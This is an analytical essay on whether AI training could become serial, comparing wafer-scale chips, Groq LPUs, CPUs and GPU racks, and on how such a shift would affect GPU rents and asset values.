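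They also combined speculative decoding with asynchronous training at a lag of one update. Without speculative decoding, the trainer waited for rollouts for 10.4 seconds of each 75-second step. Speculative decoding cut the wait to 0.6 seconds and the step to 60.5 seconds, leaving almost no delay for a faster decoding chip to remove. However, the model was small, and 12 of the 16 machines only generated rollouts. Low-latency chips might still have replaced some of those machines.

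Iso and colleagues used a simulator to project a total speed-up of 2.5 times from the two methods together, for a model with 235 billion weights on 2,048 GPUs. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, gives measurements from large training runs, in which speculative decoding made generation about twice as fast and the whole process 1.7 times as fast. When training returns to the same problems, the model's earlier answers can also serve as the draft. *SPEC-RL* (2025) describes a system that keeps as much of the previous answer as the current model accepts and writes only the rest.

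### Waiting for tools

Besides writing text, an agent runs commands, searches the web or tests a program, and reads the result before deciding what to do next. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns and 65,536 tokens per rollout.

Suppose the 100,000-token rollout in the earlier example also includes 100 tool calls of 20 seconds each. The tools add another 33 minutes. At 50 tokens per second, 1,000 updates that each wait for such a rollout take 46 days. At 1,000 tokens per second they still take 24 days, so a 20-fold increase in writing speed makes the run only 1.9 times as fast. If each rollout included a six-hour laboratory experiment, the updates would take at least 250 days on any AI chip.

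Faster CPUs can shorten some of these waits, and "Chips built to finish one task quickly" covers the demand for such CPUs. The other remedy is to run more agents at once, so the GPUs can generate text for some agents while others wait. Tools therefore make reinforcement learning more serial, but they weaken the case for addressing this with a faster AI chip.

### How much of training is reinforcement learning

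How much this matters to GPU owners depends on how much computing power goes into reinforcement learning. The share was small at first. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours on reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the pretraining computation. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, June 2025) still described AI companies' spending on it as generally small compared with pretraining.

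The use of reinforcement learning has grown quickly since then. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came from training after pretraining. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, used 20 times as much reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model as for the previous version. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that more computation went into training after pretraining than into pretraining the base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, about 85% of the computation came after pretraining, according to Creeta's blog post *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, which cites Cursor's launch graphic. That figure includes other additional training as well as reinforcement learning.

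Cursor may not be typical, because it builds on a base model that another company pretrained. The largest AI companies do not publish how they split computing between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning probably now takes a large part of their final training runs, but a precise percentage would be a guess. According to Epoch AI, final runs are a small share of research computing at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest goes to experiments, many of which can run side by side.

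Reinforcement learning may also need less concentrated hardware than pretraining. Glenn Lockwood's *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) infers that OpenAI trained its first reasoning model on a smaller, older machine than the one it used for its largest model of the time. The evidence is circumstantial. The release dates were close together, and Microsoft had announced only one giant machine. Lockwood, who used to work on Microsoft's training clusters, also examined about two dozen production runs and found that companies tended to use moderately sized clusters for hours or days.

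### Longer chains, larger batches

Yuxi Liu's conjecture requires reinforcement learning to work better with both longer chains and smaller batches. The prediction about longer chains has largely come true, but the best evidence suggests that larger batches work better.

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on the question. They found that a model's success rate on new problems, R, follows an S-shaped curve as the computation C increases:

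R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the computation needed for half the total gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. A curve fitted to the first half of a 100,000-GPU-hour run closely predicted the second half. The batch size and maximum answer length were then changed for a model with 8 billion weights.

| Rollouts per update | Maximum answer, in tokens | GPU-hours to half the gain | Ceiling on success rate |
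|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 14,000 | 2,818 | 60.5% |
| 768 | 14,000 | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| 2,048 | 14,000 | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| 768 | 32,000 | 11,272 | 64.5% |

Longer answers and larger batches each raised the ceiling by 3.5 points, with a margin of error of about two points. Both slowed early progress, so a short experiment would have wrongly favoured shorter answers and smaller batches. Runs with small batches also stopped improving on outside tests while their scores on problems like those in training were still rising.

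Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, tested the choice between parallel and serial computation more directly. They divided a fixed budget of rollouts C into

C = problems per batch × rollouts per problem × number of updates

and looked for the best division, using about 120,000 GPU-hours and three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. As the budget grew, the best number of rollouts per problem rose and then levelled off, at 512 on the easier problems. With 32 problems per batch, that is 16,384 rollouts for each update. The best number of updates also increased, so larger budgets made training longer as well as wider. Cheng and colleagues attribute the value of extra rollouts to interference between problems: an update that helps with one problem can undo progress on another, and more rollouts spread the improvement more evenly.

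Their results on hard problems partly support Liu. The best number of rollouts per problem levelled off earlier on these problems, and 512 gave a worse final result than smaller numbers. Many of the rollouts went to problems that the model could not solve, so the model did better with more frequent updates on those it had begun to solve. Even so, the best number of rollouts was higher for larger budgets than for small ones.

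There is also a theoretical reason for longer chains to need larger batches. GRPO gives a rollout one score and applies it to every token, including those that had nothing to do with the result. For a basic method of this kind, Wei and colleagues show that the gradient noise scale, ν, satisfies

ν ≤ cH / |g|² − 1

where H is the number of tokens or actions in a rollout, |g| is the length of the true gradient, and c is a bound on how much a single token can contribute. If |g| stays the same, a rollout ten times as long can be about ten times as noisy, and the trainer may need ten times as many rollouts to average the noise out. This is only an upper bound, but in simulated control tasks the measured noise did rise with the length of the rollout.

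A critic could weaken this link. The critic is a second network that estimates, partway through a rollout, how well the attempt is going, so the trainer can tell which steps helped. Wei and colleagues found that training with a critic generally worked better than GRPO at small batch sizes. The advantage disappeared by 1,024 rollouts per update at the latest in mathematics and lasted until 2,048 for terminal agents, although they trained each agent setting only once. A much better critic might therefore make small batches competitive for long tasks, as Liu's conjecture requires. At present, critics are worth their extra computation mainly on small budgets.

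Older work on games is another reason for caution. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) notes that batches in game research stayed small because frequent updates helped the program keep up with data that changed as it learned. Language models start from extensive pretraining, which may be why they tolerate much larger batches.

These batches are still too small to fill the largest data centres. If 16,384 rollouts ran on the 220,000 GPUs of Colossus 1, each rollout would have 13 GPUs, but a GPU decodes efficiently only when it handles many rollouts at once. Asynchronous training with eight batches in progress would still leave fewer rollouts than GPUs. At published batch sizes, a single run suits thousands of GPUs rather than hundreds of thousands, though a company can add more kinds of problems to each batch or run several experiments at once.

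Reinforcement learning could still become much more serial just because rollouts get longer. At 50 tokens per second, a rollout of a million tokens takes five and a half hours, so 1,000 updates that each wait for a new one would take 231 days. If training can use rollouts up to eight updates old, the minimum is 29 days at that speed and a day and a half at 1,000 tokens per second. A company training agents on tasks that long would have a good reason to buy faster chips for generation, even if its batches kept growing and its GPUs still did the rest of the training.

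## Chips built to finish one task quickly

A faster serial run needs a machine that finishes each step sooner. For a language model, the minimum time per step depends on how long it takes to read the weights from memory, pass signals between chips, and start each operation.

### Reading the weights

Because a machine has to fetch the active weights again for every token it writes,

time per token ≥ bytes of active weights / memory bandwidth

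Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, has about 31 billion weights. If each weight takes one byte and every token uses every weight, the machine has to read about 31 gigabytes per token. NVIDIA's current GPU, Rubin, has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 22 terabytes per second, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU*. NVIDIA links 72 of these GPUs into a rack and also sells the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 smaller chips for low-latency work.

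| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | Least time to read 31 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 GPU | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 9.3 milliseconds |
| One Rubin GPU | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | 1.4 milliseconds |
| Rack of 72 Rubin GPUs | 20,700 GB | 1,584 TB/s | 20 microseconds |
| One Cerebras WSE-3 wafer | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | 1.5 microseconds |
| Groq 3 LPX rack | 128 GB | 40,000 TB/s | 0.8 microseconds |

By this bound, a wafer could write nearly 700,000 tokens per second for a single user. The highest speed that the testing company Artificial Analysis has recorded for Gemma 4 31B is 3,400 tokens per second, on a Groq 3 LPX, as NVIDIA (2026) announced in August. At that speed, each token takes 294 microseconds, nearly 400 times the rack's memory bound. Memory causes most of the delay on a single GPU, but very little of it on machines that keep the weights next to the arithmetic units.

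### Signals between chips

Chips that share a layer lose time combining their partial results before the next operation can start. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, adds this delay to the memory bound. For small batches,

time per token = 2 × L × k × t × (√N − 1) + M / (N × B)

where L is the number of layers, k the number of exchanges per layer, t the time a signal takes to reach the next chip, N the number of chips, M the size of the weights and B the memory bandwidth of one chip. Adding chips shortens the second term but lengthens the first. Erdil takes t as about 1 microsecond and k as 4. The results below are for a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights in 80 layers, running on H100s.

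| Number of H100s | Signals | Reading weights | Total per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 ms | 20.9 ms | 21.2 ms |
| 26 | 2.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 4.2 ms |
| 256 | 9.6 ms | 0.2 ms | 9.8 ms |

Speed peaks at about 240 tokens per second with 26 chips. A company that used 256 would get slower answers. The formula underestimates the speed of very large groups, because engineers would connect those chips in a tree instead of a ring, but adding chips beyond some point would still slow the answers. In 2024 the fastest provider using GPUs served a model of this size at about 150 tokens per second.

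In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) assume quicker signals, with each exchange among more than 16 chips taking 1.5 microseconds and each layer needing three exchanges. A 100-layer model would spend 450 microseconds per token on signals alone, so it could not exceed about 2,200 tokens per second even if its memory were infinitely fast. They assume 0.8 microseconds per exchange on an idealised wafer, which would raise the limit to about 4,200. They estimate that new memory technologies and wafers could reach 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second on large models with long texts. They think reaching 10,000 would require smaller models, shorter texts or a way to generate text with more parallelism.

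### Starting each operation

Starting an operation on a GPU also takes a fixed amount of time, however small the operation is. Engineers can reduce this time by recording a sequence of operations in advance or merging many operations into one large program.

Each core on a wafer-scale chip stores its own schedule and starts work when its data arrive, which avoids much of the wait for instructions. But when the next operation depends on the last result, as when a mixture-of-experts model chooses which experts should handle a token, the chip normally has to consult the ordinary computer that controls it. Each round trip takes about 7,000 clock cycles. *MeshRT*, a paper from researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Microsoft, reports that these trips took up 65% to 78% of each step in tests. The researchers' software removes the trips by building the possible decisions into every core's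 schedule beforehand.

### Why fast memory is small

Wafer-scale processors and Groq's chips store weights in SRAM, the type of memory that processors use for their caches. SRAM normally takes six transistors per bit. It sits on the same silicon as the arithmetic circuits, so thousands of small blocks of it can deliver data at once over very short distances. GPUs keep most of their data in DRAM, which needs only one transistor and one capacitor per bit and is far denser. But DRAM sits on separate chips, so its data have to pass through a limited number of connections at the processor's edge.

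Moving data farther also takes more energy. *WaferLLM* (2025), a paper on software for wafers, puts the energy needed to move a bit between chips on a circuit board at tens of picojoules, compared with a few tenths of a picojoule across a wafer.

The drawback of these chips is their small memory. Davies and colleagues calculate that a machine needs at least 629 gigabytes of memory to serve the largest open models they studied. Three Rubin GPUs hold that much, whereas it would take 15 wafers, or five Groq racks with 1,280 chips in total. In practice, wafers hold less of a model than their specifications suggest, because each of the 900,000 cores has only about 48 kilobytes and, in the *MeshRT* system, has to store a complete copy of its program. A model with 18 gigabytes of weights therefore needed two wafers, and one with about 60 gigabytes needed eight.

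Designers can attach DRAM to these machines, but fetching weights from it takes longer than fetching them from on-chip memory. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that Cerebras and Groq both had to add external DRAM after language models outgrew the memory on their chips.

### What speed costs in throughput

Any machine gives up total throughput when it serves one user as fast as possible. Davies and colleagues simulated a 70-billion-weight model running on conventional chips. In their simulation, cutting each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens per second raised total throughput per watt almost 30-fold, because the chips could serve many users each time they read the weights.

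Machines with only on-chip memory benefit less from this sharing because they have little room for more users' data. In the same study, they were nearly ten times less cost-effective than DRAM-based designs when users accepted low speeds. But at the highest speeds on a small model, the simulated wafer delivered at least ten times as many tokens per watt as the conventional design.

The *MeshRT* measurements are more favorable to wafers than the simulation. *MeshRT* compared Cerebras CS-3 systems, each containing one WSE-3, with H200 GPUs, a version of the H100 with faster memory. It matched each wafer with 20 H200s, which together draw about the same power as the wafer. With both machines set up for high throughput, the wafers generated 1.2 to 2.3 times as many total tokens as the GPUs on three models, and 0.58 times as many on a fourth. Much of the difference from the simulation is due to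 software. On the same hardware, the paper's new system raised the wafers' peak throughput by up to 56 times over *WaferLLM*, the best earlier published system.

Chips that use the same amount of power can still differ in price. Stratechery says that making a working chip out of a whole wafer is difficult, which raises its price. A buyer might therefore prefer wafers when short of electricity but not when short of money.

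### Cerebras wafers

The same study has the most detailed independent comparison of speeds for a single user. The table gives tokens per second with both machines set for low latency. "Reading" means prefill, on prompts of about 4,000 tokens, and "writing" means decode.

| Model | Writing, H200s | Writing, wafers | Reading, H200s | Reading, wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 355 | 2,163 | 72,757 | 31,448 |
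| GPT-OSS-20B | 393 | 2,770 | 80,264 | 47,018 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 243 | 1,085 | 53,745 | 40,389 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 276 | 1,647 | 56,473 | 31,518 |

Wafers generated text 4.5 to 7 times as fast as GPUs but took 1.3 to 2.3 times as long to process input text. The researchers timed the parts of each model on real wafers and added up the times. For the two largest models, they timed parts on two wafers and used the results to estimate performance on the six or eight wafers that the whole model would need.

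The gain in writing speed is much smaller than the difference in memory bandwidth, which is several thousandfold. One reason is that the layers occupy different regions of the wafer, and a token is in only one of them at a time. In one arrangement for the smallest model, each layer used a block of 256 by 256 cores, about 7% of the wafer, so a single token could use only about 7% of the bandwidth at any moment. That is still enough to read all the weights in about 12 microseconds, but the token took 462, so communication and computation within each layer must be the main delays.

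Wafers can also train models. In 2023 Cerebras released Cerebras-GPT, a family of language models with up to 13 billion weights. It trained them on 16 of its earlier systems, streaming the weights in from external memory and giving each wafer a share of the batch. This was ordinary parallel training, so it didn't test how fast a wafer could finish one small step.

Keeping everything on the wafer would be much harder when training a model than when running a trained one. Training Llama-405B takes about 32 bytes of memory per weight. At that ratio, one WSE-3 has room for a model of 1.4 billion weights, while a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs has room for nearly 650 billion. Smaller batches would reduce the space needed for intermediate results, but training a large model would still require external memory or other wafers.

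### Groq's chips

Groq's chip, the LPU, achieves low latency in a different way. Each LPU has 500 megabytes of SRAM, which it reads at 150 terabytes per second, according to NVIDIA. As ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026) explains, a compiler does all the scheduling in advance. It fixes when each chip will calculate and when it will send data to its neighbours, so the chips need no circuits to manage traffic or resolve conflicts. Thousands of them can then work together as if they were one large core.

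Artificial Analysis measured 3,400 tokens per second with a prompt of 100,000 tokens, which is more impressive than the same speed with a short prompt. NVIDIA says this is four times the speed of the nearest competitor, which ServeTheHome takes to be the Cerebras CS-3. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* notes that Artificial Analysis tested a private system before its release, while the competitors' figures came from services already handling real customers. Part of the fourfold gap may therefore be due to traffic on those services rather than differences between the chips.

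NVIDIA presents the LPX only for running models and offers its GPU racks for training. An LPX rack can hold the data that training keeps for each weight of a 4-billion-weight model, at 32 bytes per weight. Somebody might adapt the design for training, but a company that needed serial training right away could not count on that.

### CPUs and GPU racks

CPUs can train any model, and they should easily beat GPUs at training very small networks one example at a time, because they start operations almost instantly. A CPU core running at 4 gigahertz goes through 18,000 clock cycles in the 4.5 microseconds that an A100 needs for one tiny matrix multiplication. Training a network with 10,000 weights on one example takes about 60,000 arithmetic operations, which a core doing 32 per cycle could finish in half a microsecond.

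A CPU loses that advantage as the network grows, because its main memory is slow. NVIDIA says Vera, its new CPU for data centres, has 88 cores and a memory bandwidth of up to 1.2 terabytes per second. Vera would need at least 26 milliseconds to read the 31 gigabytes in the Gemma example, 18 times as long as a Rubin GPU. CPUs would therefore not suit serial training of large networks unless each step used only a small part of the network.

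GPU racks can train and run models of almost any size, and linking more GPUs closely together makes them faster for a single user. In Davies and colleagues' simulation, eight GPUs with the memory of NVIDIA's previous generation could generate at most 86 tokens per second with Llama-405B, 32 could generate 290, and 128 could generate 776. Going from eight chips to 128 therefore increased the maximum speed about nine times. These limits ignore software delays, so real racks are slower, but they show that GPU buyers have some protection if customers demand lower latency.

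### Whether a wafer could finish a training step 50 times as fast

There seems to be no published comparison of the same training step on wafers and GPUs, but comparing how fast they run models gives an indirect test of the 50-fold gap in Gwern's example.

A training step on a handful of tokens resembles decode, because the machine reads all the weights and does little arithmetic with them. In decode, the wafers had a 4.5- to 7-fold advantage. A step on a whole document resembles prefill, where the wafers had no advantage. With Qwen3.5-9B, four H200s read a 4,000-token prompt in about 56 milliseconds, while two wafers with about ten times the power budget took about 130 milliseconds. The backward pass uses the same kind of large matrix multiplications, so including it would probably not help the wafers. Better software might, because the *MeshRT* researchers put less work into prefill than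 into decode.

The minimum delays also suggest a ratio well below 50. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's minimum for a step through 100 layers on GPUs is 3.6 milliseconds. A wafer would take 0.32 milliseconds if it could do each multiplication and exchange in 0.8 microseconds, the time Davies and colleagues assume for an exchange alone. That would make the wafer about 11 times as fast, but this overstates its speed because it leaves no time for arithmetic.

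Larger ratios usually come from comparing a fast machine set for low latency with GPUs set for high throughput. The ratio for the *MeshRT* wafers rises to between 10 and 15 when they are compared this way. OpenAI's fastest service for its GPT-5.6 Sol model is likewise up to 14 times as fast as its standard one. A company with an urgent serial run would set its GPUs for low latency, and it could also buy newer ones. Rubin reads its memory 6.6 times as fast as the H100, although Cerebras has a newer system too.

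The evidence therefore supports an advantage of perhaps 5- to 10-fold for steps with very few tokens, and little or none for steps with several thousand. If latency limited Gwern's entire half-year run, a competitor with GPUs would need between two and a half and five years instead of 25. That is still long enough to lose a market, but the danger would be limited to training methods that work best on a few tokens at a time. If the best batch shrank only to one document, GPUs would come close to their latency wall, but present wafers would offer no easy way past it. A chip designed specifically for serial training might do better than any of these machines, but its designers would first have to solve the problem of memory capacity.

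### GPUs for reading, other chips for writing

The chip industry has responded to these strengths and weaknesses by combining the two kinds of machine. NVIDIA licensed Groq's technology rather than buying the company. Groq described the licence as non-exclusive and announced that its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff would join NVIDIA, while Groq would remain independent under a new chief executive. w.media's *Nvidia licenses Groq’s tech for AI inference in US$ 20 billion deal* (2026) dates the agreement to 24 December 2025.

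The LPX followed and reached full production in August 2026, with the cloud company Nebius as its first customer. In this system, GPUs handle prefill and can also handle the attention part of decode, which needs memory for a growing record of the text. The LPUs handle the rest of decode. ServeTheHome reports that adding LPUs raises the highest speed per user up to fivefold. However, the system's total throughput for a given amount of power falls as the LPUs take over more work, and GPUs alone remain the most efficient choice when users can wait.

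The agreement of 1 December 2026 between NVIDIA and Cerebras applies the same division to wafers. Racks of 72 GB300 GPUs, the generation before Rubin, process the prompt, and CS-3 systems generate the answer. Between the two phases, the GPUs send the CS-3 systems the key-value cache, which holds the intermediate attention results for every token of the prompt. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026) explains that a long prompt gives the GPUs more to do but also makes the cache larger, so a congested network could use up some of the time the wafer saves. The companies plan to add Rubin GPUs and two newer Cerebras systems in 2027.

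NVIDIA says operators can move GPUs between prefill and other work as demand changes, which is the most important detail for the owner of a GPU data centre. The fast chips work alongside the GPUs, which can be used for training when fewer prompts arrive.

Cerebras has made similar arrangements with other companies. Amazon will use the CS-3 only for decode in its system, and Tom's Hardware reports that AMD and Cerebras expect up to five times as many tokens per second per watt from pairing their machines. On one GPT-OSS-120B service, Cerebras measured five times the throughput per megawatt with AMD's GPUs added as with wafers alone. This shows how much GPUs can contribute to a wafer system. There is no equivalent measurement for the NVIDIA pairing.

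### CPUs for agents

Agents have created another market for chips that finish single tasks quickly. The tools an agent uses between generating pieces of text run mostly on CPUs, and NVIDIA describes the CPU as part of the critical path, meaning that the agent has to wait for it.

NVIDIA, which also sells GPUs, is trying to sell a CPU called Vera for this purpose. It advertises that Vera completes tasks up to 1.8 times as fast as CPUs with the common x86 design, on work that includes agents and reinforcement learning. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, is one buyer. It is harder to judge how much demand agents have added, because the 1.8 figure comes from the seller and measures speed rather than sales.

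Faster CPUs become more valuable as text generation speeds up. For the 100,000-token rollout with 33 minutes of tool use, running all the tools 1.8 times as fast would cut the total time by 22% if the model wrote 50 tokens per second, and by 42% if it wrote 1,000. A company that buys low-latency chips for its agents therefore has more reason to buy fast CPUs.

Companies are buying these machines mainly to run models. Some will also generate rollouts or run tools during reinforcement learning, the closest that current demand comes to serial training. None of the agreements is for a machine that would update a model's weights in billions of tiny steps.

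## What a serial shift would do to the price of existing GPUs

If training became serial, a company that already owned GPUs would lose money only to the extent that the chips earned less than before. The size of the loss would depend on how much GPU demand comes from training and how much buyers with other uses would pay for the same chips.

### What a GPU is worth

A GPU is worth the income its owner expects from it, less the cost of running it, with later years counting for less:

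V = Σ h × (p_t − c_t) / (1 + r)^t + S / (1 + r)^T

The sum runs over the T years until the owner sells or scraps the chip. In year t, the rental price is p_t and the running cost is c_t, both per hour. The owner rents out the chip for h hours a year, r is the discount rate, and S is the resale value at the end. The formula also works for a company that uses its own chips, because the company could have rented those hours to somebody else.

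In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Suppose the owner of a two-year-old H100 starts at that price, rents the chip out for 7,000 hours a year, and pays 50 cents an hour for power, space and staff. Suppose also that rents fall by 20% a year as newer chips arrive, and that the chip has four years left and no resale value. At a discount rate of 10%, it is worth about $35,000. All of these inputs except the $2.74 are assumptions.

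If rents were 30% lower in every year, the chip would be worth about $21,000, a loss of 40%. The value falls by a larger percentage than the rent because running costs stay the same.

The available GPUs go to the users who will pay the most per hour, and the rental price for all of them is what the marginal user, the last to get a chip, will pay. If a large training run no longer needs its chips, users who would pay less take them over, and the rent falls to what the new marginal user will pay. The fall is small if many users were nearly willing to pay the old price.

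### If 30% of demand disappeared

Economists often describe such a list with a simple demand curve:

Q = A × p^(−ε)

Q is the number of GPU-hours users want at price p, and A measures the overall size of demand. The elasticity, ε, measures how strongly demand responds to price. If ε is 1, a 1% price cut raises demand by about 1%, and if ε is 2, by about 2%.

If the stock of GPUs, Q, is fixed, the price adjusts until demand equals Q. Solving for the price gives p = (A/Q)^(1/ε). If 30% of demand disappears, A falls to 0.7 times its old level and the price to 0.7^(1/ε) times its old level.

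| Elasticity | Fall in rent | Value of the example H100 | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | $27,400 | 22% |
| 1 | 30% | $21,100 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 51% | $11,500 | 67% |

The 30% is only an illustration. If the remaining uses grew by 43%, total demand would return to its old level, since 0.7 × 1.43 = 1, and the rent would not fall at all. More generally, if a share x of demand disappears, the remaining demand grows by a fraction g, and the stock of chips grows to s times its old size, then

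new price / old price = ((1 − x)(1 + g) / s)^(1/ε)

No one has measured ε well. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes usage rising faster than computing costs fall, so total spending keeps growing. That looks like an elasticity above 1, but models were also improving, which would have raised usage even at a constant price. Elasticity is probably lower in the first months after a shock than in the long run, because customers need time to find new uses for cheap computing. Rents could therefore drop sharply at first and recover later.

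The stock of chips is also growing quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, and total capacity recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. If the remaining demand also grew 2.6-fold a year, it would rise by 43% in about four and a half months. Rents would recover that quickly only if no new chips arrived in the meantime. If capacity kept growing as fast as demand, rents would stay below the level they would otherwise have reached.

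### How much computing goes into training

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs, which produce the models that companies release, used less than a quarter of research and development (R&D) computing at three AI companies. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. At the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax, over periods ending in 2025, it was 12.3% and 22.6%. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

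The Chinese companies disclosed their total spending on R&D computing when they went public. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs from the number of operations in each, using assumed rental prices and chip utilization. The MiniMax share depends heavily on its video models and falls to about 12% without them. All these are shares of money spent, and shares of operations might differ because chips stand idle more often during experiments. Money is the better measure for a GPU's owner, who charges by the hour whether the chip is busy or not.

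Companies also need GPUs to run finished models for customers. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and running models in 2025, after using a larger share for R&D in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic uses a larger share for R&D than OpenAI does. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on R&D computing and $2.7 billion on running models. Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers.

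These companies are only part of the market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Likely users of the rest include smaller developers, companies that run open models, and people working on images, biology and robotics. Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see, are another large use. Outside estimates put them at about half of Meta's AI computing in mid-2025.

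These figures give a rough estimate of how much GPU demand serial training would remove. If the five developers use half of the world's AI computing, R&D takes half to two thirds of that, and final runs take 10% to 23% of R&D, then final runs account for about 3% to 8% of the total. Losing 8% of demand would lower rents by 8% if ε is 1 and by 15% if ε is 0.5. The five developers' R&D as a whole is 25% to 33% of the total, so the 30% in the example is roughly the demand that would disappear if they stopped using GPUs for R&D.

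This calculation combines data from different companies and years, and it may understate the figure for late 2026 because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the market. In Epoch AI's example, two companies with a 20% share that grow a third faster than the world as a whole would double their share in about two and a half years.

Experiments are less certain to leave GPUs than the final runs are. Researchers can run thousands of small experiments side by side, even if each one is serial. But if each step took five to ten times as long on GPUs, an experiment that takes a day on a fast chip would take about a week, and a company in a race would pay a lot to avoid that. Other R&D, such as generating synthetic data, would stay parallel. GPUs would therefore probably lose more than the final runs but less than the whole 30%.

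### Demand that would remain or grow

A serially trained model could still run on GPUs, as Gwern accepts in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, because different users' requests are independent. The main exception would be customers who insist on very fast answers, but even for them, GPUs would probably process the prompts, as in systems that pair GPUs with Groq's or Cerebras's chips.

A better model would also attract more use. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, during a boom in programming agents. In the second quarter it took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). If serial training produced a far better model, demand for running it could easily grow by more than the 43% in the example.

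The best evidence that training chips can be used for other work is Anthropic's use of SpaceX's Colossus 1, a former training site, to serve its customers. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that Anthropic would pay up to $15 billion a year for all of that site and part of a second one, possibly well above the normal price. By October Anthropic had signed deals with SpaceX for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. But these deals were signed during a shortage. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If every large developer stopped training on GPUs, their chips would all come onto the market at the same time.

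GPUs are also programmable, so engineers can adapt them to new algorithms. A chip that could run only one kind of network would be worth little if that network went out of use. Other companies' AI chips are adaptable in much the same way, which limits how well GPUs would hold their price. Anthropic has software that moves its work between NVIDIA and AMD GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. A serial shift would free TPUs and Trainium chips from training too, and they would compete with GPUs for the remaining work. The stock Q in the demand formula should therefore include all of these chips, not only GPUs.

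Better software can push GPU rents up or down. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much of this work. An hour on an old GPU becomes more useful to whoever rents it, but serving the same number of users takes fewer GPUs. Rents rise only if demand for the agents' work grows faster than the capacity to do it.

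### A dominant leader and its competitors' debts

If the first company with a serially trained model took most of its competitors' customers, it would need chips to serve them, and the competitors would have chips they no longer needed. Demand for GPUs would move from one company to another rather than disappear. GPU rents might still fall, because a company that faces many sellers and few competing buyers can bargain hard. Without serious competitors, the company could also charge more for its model and sell less of it, which would reduce demand for chips.

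In such bargaining, according to *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), an owner will not accept less than it would get by switching the chips off, and a buyer will not pay more than it would cost to produce the same computing itself. At the cloud company CoreWeave, Microsoft provided 67% of revenue in 2025, and the largest customer still provided 40% in the first half of 2026. A single leader would have less power across the whole market than the largest customer has at CoreWeave. If more than half of AI computing serves people outside the five largest developers, demand from those people would help hold up the price.

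Long contracts would delay the effect for some owners. Anthropic has committed to spending $542 billion to $567 billion on future computing and infrastructure. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. An AI company that lost its customers to a serial leader would still owe rent, but the owners of its chips would receive their full income only while it could pay.

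Not all of these agreements are firm. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that $213.8 billion of Anthropic's arrangements are conditional or can end early. The SpaceX agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and from early 2027 either side can end them on 90 days' notice. A fall in demand could then reduce the GPU owner's income within about three months.

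Many owners have also borrowed against their chips. Cape Fear Advisors report that CoreWeave's lenders depreciate a GPU evenly to zero over six years. If the example H100 cost $30,000, the lenders would value it at $20,000 after two years. Suppose they had lent 70% of that, or $14,000. If demand then fell by 30%, the chip would be worth $21,100 at an elasticity of 1, enough to cover the loan. At an elasticity of 0.5, it would be worth only $11,500, and the lenders could lose money if the borrower defaulted.

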